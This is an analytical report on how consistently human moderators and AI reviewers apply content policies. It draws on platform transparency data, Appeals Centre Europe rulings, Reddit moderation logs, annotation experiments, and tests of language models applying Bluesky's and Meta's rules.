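| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| All policies | 81% | 35% |

The policies for which moderators make most of the removals have low restoration rates. Moderators may be more accurate than software, but a low rate can't distinguish good first decisions from errors that both reviewers make. Hateful conduct has the lowest rate in the table, even though it is one of the hardest policies to apply. This may be because users appeal against many correct removals, or because the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake, as happened with the Argentine poem.

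Facebook also reversed its decision less often when it had left a post up. Users made 1.94 million complaints about such decisions on ordinary posts, and Facebook then removed about 190,000 items, or 10%.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions across all platforms in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The 30% figure is not an error rate for all moderation, because users choose which decisions to appeal. It also doesn't measure how often moderators disagree, since software may have made the original decision, the reversal or both.

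The Act's reporting rules reveal much less about human error. Large platforms must report how accurate their automated systems are in each EU language, but for moderators they must report numbers, qualifications, language skills and training. Facebook's table by language therefore shows the share of automated removals that it later reversed, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These figures do not measure the error rates of moderators who speak those languages.

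The number of moderators is a poor substitute for a measure of how often they agree. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* found that X, LinkedIn and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2025. According to a summary of the report, Facebook and Instagram share 25. A platform without Danish speakers will probably misread some Danish posts, but having 25 does not show that they would agree with one another.

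Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, overturned 77% of the 1,565 platform decisions it had ruled on by August 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). But in more than half of all the cases, the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. After seeing the content, it upheld 23% of all decisions and overturned 25%, so platforms lost only slightly more than half of the cases it reviewed.

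In the next reporting year, April 2025 to March 2026, which overlaps the previous period by five months, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. RTÉ reports that the centre could do this in nearly 3,000 of more than 10,000 decisions. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre complains that the share of cases in which platforms supply content has stopped growing.

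The centre was especially critical of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reports that it overturned 70% of about 1,400 such decisions. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Differences between platforms may partly reflect which users brought cases and which content the centre could see.

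Error rates for one platform can differ widely depending on which decisions are counted. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. This figure and the centre's 83% could both be right, because TikTok was counting actions it took against posts, while the centre was judging disputed posts that TikTok had left up.

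A decision that the centre overturns is not always a moderator's mistake. In one case, a French user complained about a Facebook post that said people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta's review found no violation. The centre recommended removal based on the general rationale for the hateful conduct policy and Meta's stated values. Moderators who must apply the letter of a rule could not have removed the post on those grounds, so the disagreement was partly due to the different standards that the centre and the moderators applied.

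### The missing agreement rate

None of these figures shows how often two moderators agree, and agreement cannot be calculated from precision. Two moderators could each have 90% precision even if one removed twice as many posts as the other.

Meta could calculate an agreement rate for its annotators from data it already collects. Among items that two annotators label, the share that goes to a tiebreaker is the disagreement rate. For prevalence samples, where more than 99% of views involve no violation, kappa would be more informative than raw agreement. Agreement figures for removed posts, broken down by policy and language, would also be useful. The results might still not apply to moderators, who may have less time for each post.

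Meta may have similar data on live posts. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions Dynamic Multi-Review, a system meant to improve accuracy and reduce wrongful removals. If the system sends a post to several moderators, as its name suggests, their first answers would directly measure agreement.

When several people in the EU report the same Facebook post as illegal, a moderator reviews it once and Facebook applies that decision to the duplicate reports "to avoid conflicting decisions". Everyone who reported the post gets the same answer, but Facebook does not find out whether a second moderator would have decided differently.

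## Research that measures agreement under a shared rule

Platforms don't publish how often two moderators agree, so researchers have had to find data on agreement elsewhere. Some have used the public logs of Reddit's volunteer moderators. Others have asked moderators or annotators to judge the same items separately, which also lets researchers test whether a written rule increases agreement.

### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

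Volunteers moderate each of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and write its rules, which apply in addition to Reddit's own. Most subreddits keep their moderation logs private, but some publish them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed public logs from 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. The logs record about 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments. People took 56% of these actions, and bots took the rest.

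The study counts a comment as disputed if more than one moderator acted on it and it received both an approval and a removal. Bots count as moderators, so a comment that a keyword filter removes and a volunteer restores is counted as disputed even though no two people disagreed.

The main finding, that one in seven moderation cases was disputed, is based on the share of actions that were disputed (13.54%), not the share of comments. A disputed comment involves at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions cover at most about 289,000 comments, or roughly 8% of the total.

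It is also unclear how many of the disputes were between people. By one breakdown, 54% of disputes involved only people and 46% involved at least one bot. By another, a bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and a person acted both first and last in only 8%. A dispute that involves only people must begin and end with a person, so the 54% and the 8% can't describe the same set of disputes.

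The two breakdowns could in theory be reconciled if one counts actions and the other counts comments. But disputes between people would then need to average about 14 times as many actions as other disputes, which means at least 27 approvals and removals of a single comment. In the abstract of the version published in May 2026, Alipour and colleagues still say that almost half of the disputes involved automated decisions, which matches the first breakdown. Another part of their analysis fits the second breakdown better, because they found only 11,587 pairs of people who had contradicted each other, which is very few if people-only disputes account for more than 311,000 actions. Disputes only between people make up about 7% of all moderation actions if the first breakdown is right, and about 1% if the second is.

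Many of the other disputes were routine corrections. When a bot took the first action in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. One filter removed a joke in which a user called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a ban on transgender topics. These filters apply rules literally, so two copies of the same filter would have agreed on both comments.

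### What moderators disputed and who prevailed

Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have a usable reason in the logs. Among these, excluding comments that moderators handled as part of a whole thread, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one subreddit descend on another to manipulate its discussions) were also more common among disputed cases. Cases involving format rules, such as comment length, were mostly undisputed.

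We would expect this pattern if people agree more on observable features than on intent. A moderator can count the characters in a comment but has to guess whether its author is trolling. However, keyword filters also cause disputes, which makes the pattern weaker evidence than it looks. A crude filter for racial slurs will produce many disputes labelled as hate speech even if every human moderator reads the hate speech rule the same way.

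To separate hard cases from routine corrections, Alipour and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the final decision from the text of the comment alone. They then calculated how much the text had helped:

score = log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

Half of the comments in this test were removed, so each decision had a probability of 0.5 without the text. If the classifier gave the actual decision a probability of 0.8 with the text, the score was about 0.68. A negative score means the text lowered the probability of the actual decision.

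Comments that human moderators disputed among themselves generally scored lower than those they handled without a dispute. Comments in disputes involving bots scored higher, which suggests that many of these disputes had an obvious answer that the bot missed. One comment in a dispute between human moderators said only that something had turned out to be "a good experiment". Moderators eventually removed it, although its score of −2.9 means the classifier gave removal a probability of about 7%. The reason for removal must lie outside the text, perhaps in the thread, the author's history or the moderators' own views. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

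When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small gap among moderators whose start dates span 13 years, and it may instead reflect new moderators' reluctance to overrule senior ones. The researchers treat the last action on a comment as the correct one, so their results can't show that the more experienced moderator was right.

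### Disagreements that logs miss

A moderation log can't show disagreement about a comment that only one moderator reviewed. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Venire* that most comments in a subreddit's log have only one decision, because moderators don't usually return to old cases. If moderators would disagree about 20% of comments, but only a random 10% of comments get a second review, the log will show disputes on just 2% of comments.

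Moderators are probably more likely to revisit a comment if its author complains or a colleague raises it, and those comments are probably harder than average. The dispute rate among comments with two decisions would therefore probably overestimate the rate for all comments, while the rate across the whole log underestimates it.

Many comments also never reach a moderator. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that in 2020, moderators of the 97 most popular subreddits removed only one in ten comments that broke widely accepted norms. When a user complains that a similar comment stayed up, it is often because no moderator made a decision about it.

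Moderators may not notice their own disagreements. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators from different subreddits, and five thought disagreements were rare. Some attributed this to a small team or straightforward rules. But a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where users invite others to argue against their opinions, said of a typical decision that "very rarely are the other moderators going to even be aware of it".

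### Moderators who judged the same comments separately

Koshy and colleagues found only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators of the same subreddit disagree. One was of Reddit's science community, which removes comments that fall short of its standards for scientific discussion, and the other was of r/ChangeMyView. In both, moderators reviewed comments that users had already posted. In related work, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, Lucas (2019) also collected the science moderators' reasons for removing comments, which Meta doesn't record.

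In the science community, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46. On r/ChangeMyView, moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments, although Koshy and colleagues elsewhere report 16%. If each comment has one right answer, the moderators' average error rate was at least half their disagreement rate, or 11.5% in the science community and 6.5% on r/ChangeMyView.

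The moderators disagreed more often with their subreddits' original decisions, in 28% of 246 judgments in one study and 26% of 1,020 in the other. (*Venire* attributes the 28% to the science community, but the sample sizes suggest that it belongs to r/ChangeMyView.) The gap may be wider because the original moderator had seen more of the thread or knew the author's history, because the rules had changed, or because a bot had made the original decision.

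Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed the moderators partly to check that each comment came with enough context to judge it. They chose comments that users had reported, so the disagreement rate applies to reported comments and would probably be lower across all comments.

Reviewers appear to disagree less when they know what the first moderator decided. On the technology site Slashdot, moderators rated one another's decisions, and 92% of the ratings were "fair", according to research by Lampe and Resnick that Koshy and colleagues cite. A moderator can rate a decision fair even if they would have decided differently. Slashdot's rules and users differ from Reddit's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an audit is likely to find less disagreement if it shows reviewers the original decision.

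Koshy and colleagues also surveyed 798 users of r/ChangeMyView. More than 70% supported four of the subreddit's five rules, but users' opinions on particular comments correlated with moderators' decisions at only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. The correlations were only slightly higher when users tried to predict those decisions. People can therefore know and support a rule without being able to tell how moderators will apply it.

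### Whether people can recognise a contentious case

Escalation depends on moderators noticing that a case is difficult. *Venire* tested this ability in paid annotators, who applied r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2, which bans rudeness and hostility towards other users, to real comments from the subreddit. The annotators read condensed guidelines, which they could reopen at any time, and did three practice questions that showed the moderators' decisions with short explanations.

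For 200 of the comments, the annotators also predicted whether at least five of six other people would agree on the answer, and they earned a small bonus for each correct prediction. Their predictions were right 62% of the time, but they identified only 40% of the comments that divided the others. When they predicted a division, they were right 52% of the time. These figures imply that about 39% of the comments divided the annotators, even though everyone had the same guidelines.

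These results suggest that telling moderators to escalate when in doubt will miss many contentious cases, because the moderator who sees the case may feel no doubt. Even a perfect prediction of disagreement would not have flagged the Knin cartoon, because Meta's reviewers all agreed on it.

Koshy and colleagues simulated a system that sends some comments to a panel of up to three people and the rest to one person. The system had to send about 60% of the Rule 2 comments to a panel to be nearly as consistent as if it had sent them all. They measured success by how often the final decision matched the majority of all the annotators, so the simulation doesn't show whether panels would correct errors that most annotators share.

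### Whether a written rule raises agreement

Annotators agree very little when they have no clear rule. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated the toxicity of each comment on a five-point scale. All five gave the same rating for only 15% of comments. When they chose categories such as insult or sexual harassment, the typical group's kappa was 0.10. Koshy and colleagues note that the survey did not clearly define toxicity, so some raters may have disagreed about what the word meant rather than about the comments.

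A definition alone may not make raters agree much more. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked two groups of internet users to judge German tweets about refugees. One group first read a definition of hate speech. Their opinions moved some way towards the definition, but agreement was very low in both groups and no higher in the group that had read it.

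Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) reached a more encouraging result in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They gave three groups of annotators the same posts but different instructions:

| Instructions | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Give your own opinion on whether the post is hateful | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

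The group with the short definition did no better than the group with no rule, which is consistent with the finding by Ross and colleagues. The studies seem to conflict only if a definition is treated as equivalent to detailed guidelines. A definition might say that hate speech attacks people because of their nationality, but annotators still have to decide whether a sarcastic remark about refugees is an attack. Detailed guidelines settle many such questions in advance. The tasks also differed, because Ross and colleagues asked what people thought, including whether a tweet should be banned, whereas Röttger and colleagues told the group with detailed guidelines to set their own views aside.

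This is the best experimental support for Facebook's decision to replace moderators' own judgment with literal rules. It also fits Dave Willner's recollection that moderators in the company's internal test often disagreed when they used their own judgment. But the experiment used guidelines that annotators could read in one sitting, not hundreds of pages that changed several times a month. It therefore doesn't show whether agreement falls once the rules become too long to remember.

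### Facebook's standards and deleted Arabic posts

For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448, mostly about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten other Arab annotators then judged each post twice, once under Facebook's public Community Standards and once according to their personal opinion.

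Annotators found no violation in about 60% of their judgments under Facebook's standards, but 71% of their personal opinions were that the post should stay up. In at least about 11% of judgments, then, an annotator thought a post broke the rules but would have left it up, so the annotators did not simply repeat their own views when they applied the standards. These totals don't show whether the written standards made the annotators agree more with one another.

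The same annotators also answered both questions about each post, so one answer may have influenced the other. For example, an annotator who thinks a post should stay up may read the rules leniently. Using separate groups, as Röttger and colleagues did in their experiment, would avoid this problem.

The 60% is not an estimate of how often Facebook wrongly deletes Arabic posts, because users supplied the posts, and people who felt wronged were probably more willing to take part. The annotators also had the public standards but not the internal guidance that Facebook's moderators use. For example, Magdy and colleagues note that Facebook had banned posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and lifted the ban in 2024 for posts that broke no other rule. An annotator who had read the public standards carefully might still not expect Facebook to remove a post because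 of that word.

### A policy that barely changed accuracy

*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) also compared people who had no definition with people who had a real platform policy, but it measured accuracy instead of agreement. The researchers told American annotators that they were moderating a website about to ban political content. One group used their own judgment to decide whether each tweet was political, and the other applied Twitter's official policy on political content.

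Giving annotators the policy made little difference. When they labelled a tweet as political, they were right 73% of the time without the policy and 79% of the time with it. They found 69% of the political tweets without it and 67% with it. A statistical model of individual decisions found no clear overall effect of the policy.

This result is weak evidence about whether Twitter's policy was clear, because the correct answers came from two experts who had labelled the tweets using a definition of political content from academic research. An annotator who applied Twitter's policy perfectly would have been marked wrong wherever the two definitions differed. Platform audits carry the same risk when auditors and moderators work from different versions of a rule.

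The experiment also provides a rare check on whether people agree with themselves. Each annotator judged ten tweets, two of which were repeats. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues excluded 43 people, about one in ten of those who had agreed to the use of their data, for answering the repeats inconsistently. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's participant counts don't add up. These people gave inconsistent answers within a session of about 15 minutes, under one set of instructions, when they might have remembered their earlier answers. A moderator who sees hundreds of posts a day and meets a similar one weeks later would probably be less consistent.

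### What discussion resolved in Tigray

*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study by the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities on tweets about the 2020–2022 war in northern Ethiopia. Seven annotators, including journalists, activists and former moderators, spent four months labelling tweets under a codebook based on X's policies. They labelled up to 55 a week and then met to discuss their disagreements.

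The annotators disagreed on 71% of posts before discussion and 40% after it, so discussion resolved a little under half of the disagreements.

The 71% may not be comparable with the 23% in Reddit's science community, which is for pairs of moderators. If all seven Tigray annotators labelled each post, and anything short of a unanimous answer counted as a disagreement, the rate would be high even if the annotators were fairly consistent. For example, if each person gave the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 84% of the time, the seven would not be unanimous on about 70% of posts, but two picked at random would disagree on only 27%, which is close to the Reddit figure.

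The annotators' knowledge affected what they noticed. Journalists were better at identifying misinformation, while activists who worked locally were better at spotting slurs against particular communities. Words had different connotations in different dialects. Some new dehumanising terms were missing from the codebook, so an annotator who recognised one had to choose between labelling it by its meaning and following the written rule. Even with their cultural knowledge, the annotators struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising.

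According to Iyer, the label a group reached through discussion differed from the one a majority vote would have produced 51% of the time, and sometimes one annotator persuaded all the others. That annotator may have known something the others didn't, or may just have been more forceful. Without an independent way to establish the right label, the study can't show how often discussion improved the answer.

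Thebault-Spieker's two experts had more success. They agreed on about 76% of their first batch of tweets, discussed the differences, and then agreed on about 91% of a new batch, with a kappa of 0.81. Because the second batch was new, they must have learned something they could apply to other tweets. But there were only two experts, both from the same research team, and practice alone might account for some of the improvement. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), in which people discussed moderation decisions about tweets, found that open political signalling limits the benefit of working together.

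The Tigray researchers also interviewed 15 former moderators who had worked for one outsourcing company on a large social media platform. The moderators said they needed regional language skills to be hired, yet often had to review posts in languages or dialects they didn't know. The company tested their cultural knowledge with questions about public figures and political events, but anyone could look up much of this information. It settled disagreements by majority vote, so the largest ethnic group among the moderators won whether or not it was right. The moderators wanted to discuss difficult posts but said that managers devalued or ignored their views, and that the platform's representatives usually had the final say.

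If that account is accurate, majority voting could make decisions more consistent but less accurate. The largest group's view would become the official answer, and the final decisions alone wouldn't show that others had objected. But the evidence comes from interviews with people who had left one company, which can't show how often this happened.

### Which causes have experimental support

These studies support some explanations for disagreement much better than others:

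| Possible cause | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that lack detail | Röttger and colleagues compared three sets of instructions on the same posts | Guidelines were far shorter than a platform's |
| No discussion | Agreement rose after discussion in Tigray and between two experts | No comparison group that judged the posts again without discussion |
| Lack of local knowledge | Tigray annotators with different backgrounds noticed different things | Few annotators, and nobody assigned their knowledge at random |
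| Missing context | The text of a comment did little to predict the outcome of disputes between people on Reddit | The moderators' own views could also explain this |
| Too little time | Moderators' accounts of their work | None of these studies varied the time that people had |

Only the effect of detailed rules has strong experimental support. The earlier survey by Lien and Vishwanath adds some evidence that language matters, since people judged Mandarin posts differently when they read them in machine translation. Individual Oversight Board cases, such as the Argentine poem, are convincing evidence that context matters, but none of these studies tested whether moderators who see a whole thread agree with each other more than those who see a single comment.

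Time pressure is the explanation that moderators give most often, but it has the least experimental support. It may well matter, though its effect probably depends on the post. Extra time should help someone who needs to read a caption or remember an exception, but not moderators who have all learned the same wrong reading of a rule. In the last *Venire* task, annotators took an average of 20 minutes to label 40 comments, or about 30 seconds each. Facebook's moderators reported working at a similar pace, so the annotators did not disagree less or more because of unusually generous time limits. However, they worked in short sessions and could not lose a job over a few errors.

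Annotators differ from working moderators in other ways that could raise or lower agreement. Moderators have weeks of training, regular audits and colleagues to consult, which should make their decisions more consistent. They also have to remember many rules, keep up with frequent changes and look at disturbing material all day. Most annotators in these experiments applied one rule to a small number of posts. Röttger and colleagues' kappa of 0.78 shows how much agreement detailed guidelines can produce under favourable conditions, but the result can't be assumed to apply to a moderation site. The two Reddit studies used real moderators, but they were volunteers who helped run their own communities. None of these studies measures agreement among the outsourced moderators who apply one company's rules across dozens of countries.

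## Whether AI reviewers apply the same policy more consistently

Many differences between moderators arise because a platform needs thousands of them. They train at different sites, speak different dialects and hear about rule changes at different times. An AI reviewer, a model that applies a written policy to posts, could remove those differences. A platform can give one model the full policy along with every post, so its decisions don't depend on what someone remembers from training. When the policy team rewrites a sentence, the new version can apply to every decision at once, whereas Facebook's outsourced moderators waited four days to hear about the exception for the Burt Reynolds photograph.

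A model is also easier to test than a workforce. A platform can show it the same 10,000 posts before and after a change and count the decisions that differ. The platform can ask the model for a reason each time, which Meta doesn't get from its moderators. But a model can apply the same wrong interpretation of the policy to every post, and a second model may interpret the policy differently.

### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

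Meta (2026) announced in March that it would phase in more advanced AI systems over the next few years, and said AI would help it apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". In early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. According to the same report, language models in Meta's tests made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

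Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, and 900 of them broke the rules. If an AI reviewer finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, it will remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake. Precision rises modestly, from 90% to about 92%. This calculation assumes that by "mistakes" Meta means wrongful removals. If the 13% average includes the test on sexual solicitation, the typical improvement on other policies must have been smaller, and on some of them the AI may have done worse than people.

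It is also unclear which model produced these results. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, by the time of the Financial Times report Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave The Guardian the same two figures and attributed them to its "latest tests".

Meta employees gave The Guardian a very different account, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that employees who tried to get a wrong decision corrected sometimes found that the responsible team no longer existed.

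The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose moderators make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, while the AI makes mistakes on 7% of posts in the languages it handles best and 15.5% in the others. If the other languages account for a fifth of all posts, the AI's overall rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the moderators' rate. But users of those languages would see over 50% more mistakes than before.

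The employees' accounts can't show how common the errors are. People inside a company hear mostly about decisions that went wrong, and these employees had watched colleagues lose their jobs. Some of the problems they describe, such as the difficulty of finding anyone to fix a mistake, may result from the staff cuts rather than the quality of the AI's decisions. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing its test results by language and policy.

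### Who labelled the answer key

Meta says that before deployment it compares each AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". Those reviewers probably know the rules better than a new moderator. But heise also reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the reviewers who decided those appeals and the experienced reviewers misunderstand a rule in the same way, the model will learn the misunderstanding and the resulting errors will count as correct in the comparison.

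If the experienced reviewers are wrong about 5% of posts, a model that copied them exactly would score 100% against their labels, while a moderator who got every post right would score only 95%. For instance, a model trained on the reviews of the Knin cartoon would probably have left it up, and that decision would have been marked correct against the same reviewers' labels.

The result also depends on which people the AI was compared with. A moderator who decides in ten seconds is easier to outperform than a specialist who has time to read a whole thread. Meta's two percentages don't show how long the moderators had, or whether they and the AI saw the same context. According to heise, critics inside Meta said the company lacked adequate measures of the AI's performance. Meta rejects that criticism.

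None of the published figures measures consistency. A system could make 13% fewer mistakes than people and still treat near-identical posts differently.

### Four models with the same policy

Researchers outside the companies have begun to test whether different models apply one platform's policy the same way. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, agreeing with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then gave several models the policy and the same posts to label.

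In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged that about 27 broke the rules. The table compares four models and Bluesky's existing system with those judgments:

| Reviewer | Share of flagged posts that broke the rules | Share of rule-breaking posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's existing system | 100% | 12% |

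These figures imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 posts and Gemini 3.5 about 33, although both had the same instructions. The models still agreed on most of the sample, because nearly all of it was harmless.

The models disagreed most on a separate set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as problematic. Even there, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, with an agreement of 0.78 on AC1. AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa and tends to be higher when one answer is very common, so this figure can't be compared directly with the kappas of Reddit's moderators.

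The written policy does not seem to be the main reason for this agreement, because the models also agreed closely when they had only a short description of each label. Each model changed just 4–5% of its decisions as the researchers added or removed parts of the policy. The details still roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Both results are possible when violations are rare. For example, a model that flags 80 posts in 1,000 with short instructions and 40 with detailed ones has changed only 4% of its decisions. Much of the agreement may come from similarities in how companies train their models. If so, two models are not fully independent reviewers, and they could make the same mistake.

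Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to justify their decisions by citing passages from the policy. When Gemma and Qwen chose the same label, they cited much the same rules, with a correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen considered acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. The moderators who split over the Instagram post about Arabic slurs may have divided in a similar way. These citations call for some caution, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

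Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and decided whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27 on this question and 0.25 on which model had cited better support from the policy. They agreed on the better decision for only 40% of the posts that one model labelled rude and the other labelled acceptable. Agreement was bound to be lower than in the original labelling, since the models had disagreed on all of these posts and each question had four possible answers. But when Gemma labelled a post as sexual and Qwen labelled it as pornography, the researchers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time.

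A platform that adopts one model will get consistent decisions on the posts that even the researchers couldn't agree on. But its choice of model will determine those decisions, and the platform won't have resolved what its rule means.

The study's answer key may contain errors, a common weakness in such studies. The researchers are not professional moderators, and they judged that only 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled really broke its rules. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers gave the models the rules of the company that supplies Bluesky's automated labels. The policy was also short, at about 3,000 words. By the researchers' count, Meta's has more than 26,000, with many more exceptions that two models could apply differently.

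### Models without a shared policy

Models differ much more visibly when nobody tells them what to look for. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, so the target could change while everything else stayed the same. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Google's Perspective API to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation tool. For sentences attacking "woke people", they ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

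The systems' scores differ more than their decisions do. Some systems output a confidence that a sentence is hateful, while others rate it on a scale, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. The researchers also withheld a definition of hate speech to see what each system would flag by default. Their results therefore show how far the systems differ when used as supplied, but not how far they would differ under one detailed policy.

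According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Mistral tool treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, whereas other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. This difference would matter a great deal to users who reclaim slurs. The systems tested are now old, but every new model also has to be checked for this kind of tendency, because a written exception may not override it.

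A new policy can reach every decision at once only if the model follows the new text. Majumdar and colleagues found evidence that a specialised safety model may not. Meta's Llama Guard 4 learned a fixed list of harms in training. When the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy and a random sample of posts, only 16% of the posts it flagged broke the rules, and it caught half of all the posts in the sample that did. For the general-purpose model Meta built it from, the figures were 30% and 83%.

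### Small changes in the prompt or the post

Even a model that follows the policy may respond to details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested two changes that kept the prompt's meaning: rewording the policy, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one benchmark with the original prompt, 49% with the reworded policy and 33% with the swapped letters. On another benchmark, Gemma 2 9B flagged too much with the original letters but missed 46% of violations when they were swapped. A third small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, changed much less.

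Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but models also give inconsistent answers outside moderation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, across several models and general question-answering benchmarks, 15–30% of questions received at least two different answers when the researchers paraphrased them.

A platform that uses the same prompt for every post avoids this kind of inconsistency between posts. But a policy team might tidy a paragraph of the prompt without meaning to change the rule and still shift thousands of decisions. The same edit to human moderators' guidelines would probably have little effect, since few moderators would notice it.

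Differences in the posts themselves are harder to control. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that cues to a speaker's ethnicity could change a model's decision on whether a message was hateful. The size of the effect varied by ethnicity, and larger models were more robust. Replacing thousands of moderators with a single model that reacts to such cues could still leave some inconsistency, because two users who make the same remark in different dialects could get different decisions under the same policy.

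There is less evidence on whether a model gives the same answer when it is given the same post twice. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, a model chooses the most probable word each time. Majumdar and colleagues used this setting, as did Fasching and Lelkes where the systems allowed it. That is sensible for moderation, but neither study measured how much answers vary under ordinary settings. Changing the prompt can still change the answer at temperature zero. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model? (2025)* reports that models at this setting labelled hate speech differently depending on which personality type the prompt told them to adopt.

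### Disputed comments and real comment sections

Posts that moderators disagree about are a harder test for AI reviewers than typical posts. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models 24,000 cases from their Reddit logs, along with the name, description and rules of each subreddit. Moderators had removed the comment in half the cases. The researchers scored the models with macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would score about 0.5 on this sample.

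The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.61 on comments that human moderators had handled without a dispute. It scored 0.59 on disputes involving bots, many of which had an obvious answer, and 0.51 on disputes between people, which is barely better than chance.

That result is weaker evidence of the model's judgment than it seems. The last moderator's action counted as correct, so the model had to predict which of two disagreeing people would prevail. An experienced moderator might not do much better from the text alone. The model also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases involving bots, so disagreement can't be the only reason for low scores. In many cases the reason for a removal was probably in context the model wasn't given, such as the rest of the thread. The six models are also well behind the best current ones, and a stronger model would probably interpret the rules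 better, but it would still lack that context.

In a further analysis of disputed cases, the model's baseline chance of matching a moderator's decision also varied by subreddit, typically from 46% to 60%. Moderators in different communities can deliberately interpret similar rules differently. A single model that ignored those differences would be more uniform, but it would be wrong more often by each community's own standards.

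*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares an AI system with professional moderators on comments from the news site AOL, using decisions supplied by OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment sections. The AI and the professionals reached the same decision on six of ten comments. They agreed on both threats of violence and both personal attacks but on neither of the two examples of hate speech. Three of the four disagreements were comments that the AI published and a professional later blocked. Kappa calculated from these figures is only 0.2, though with ten comments it could easily have been much higher or lower.

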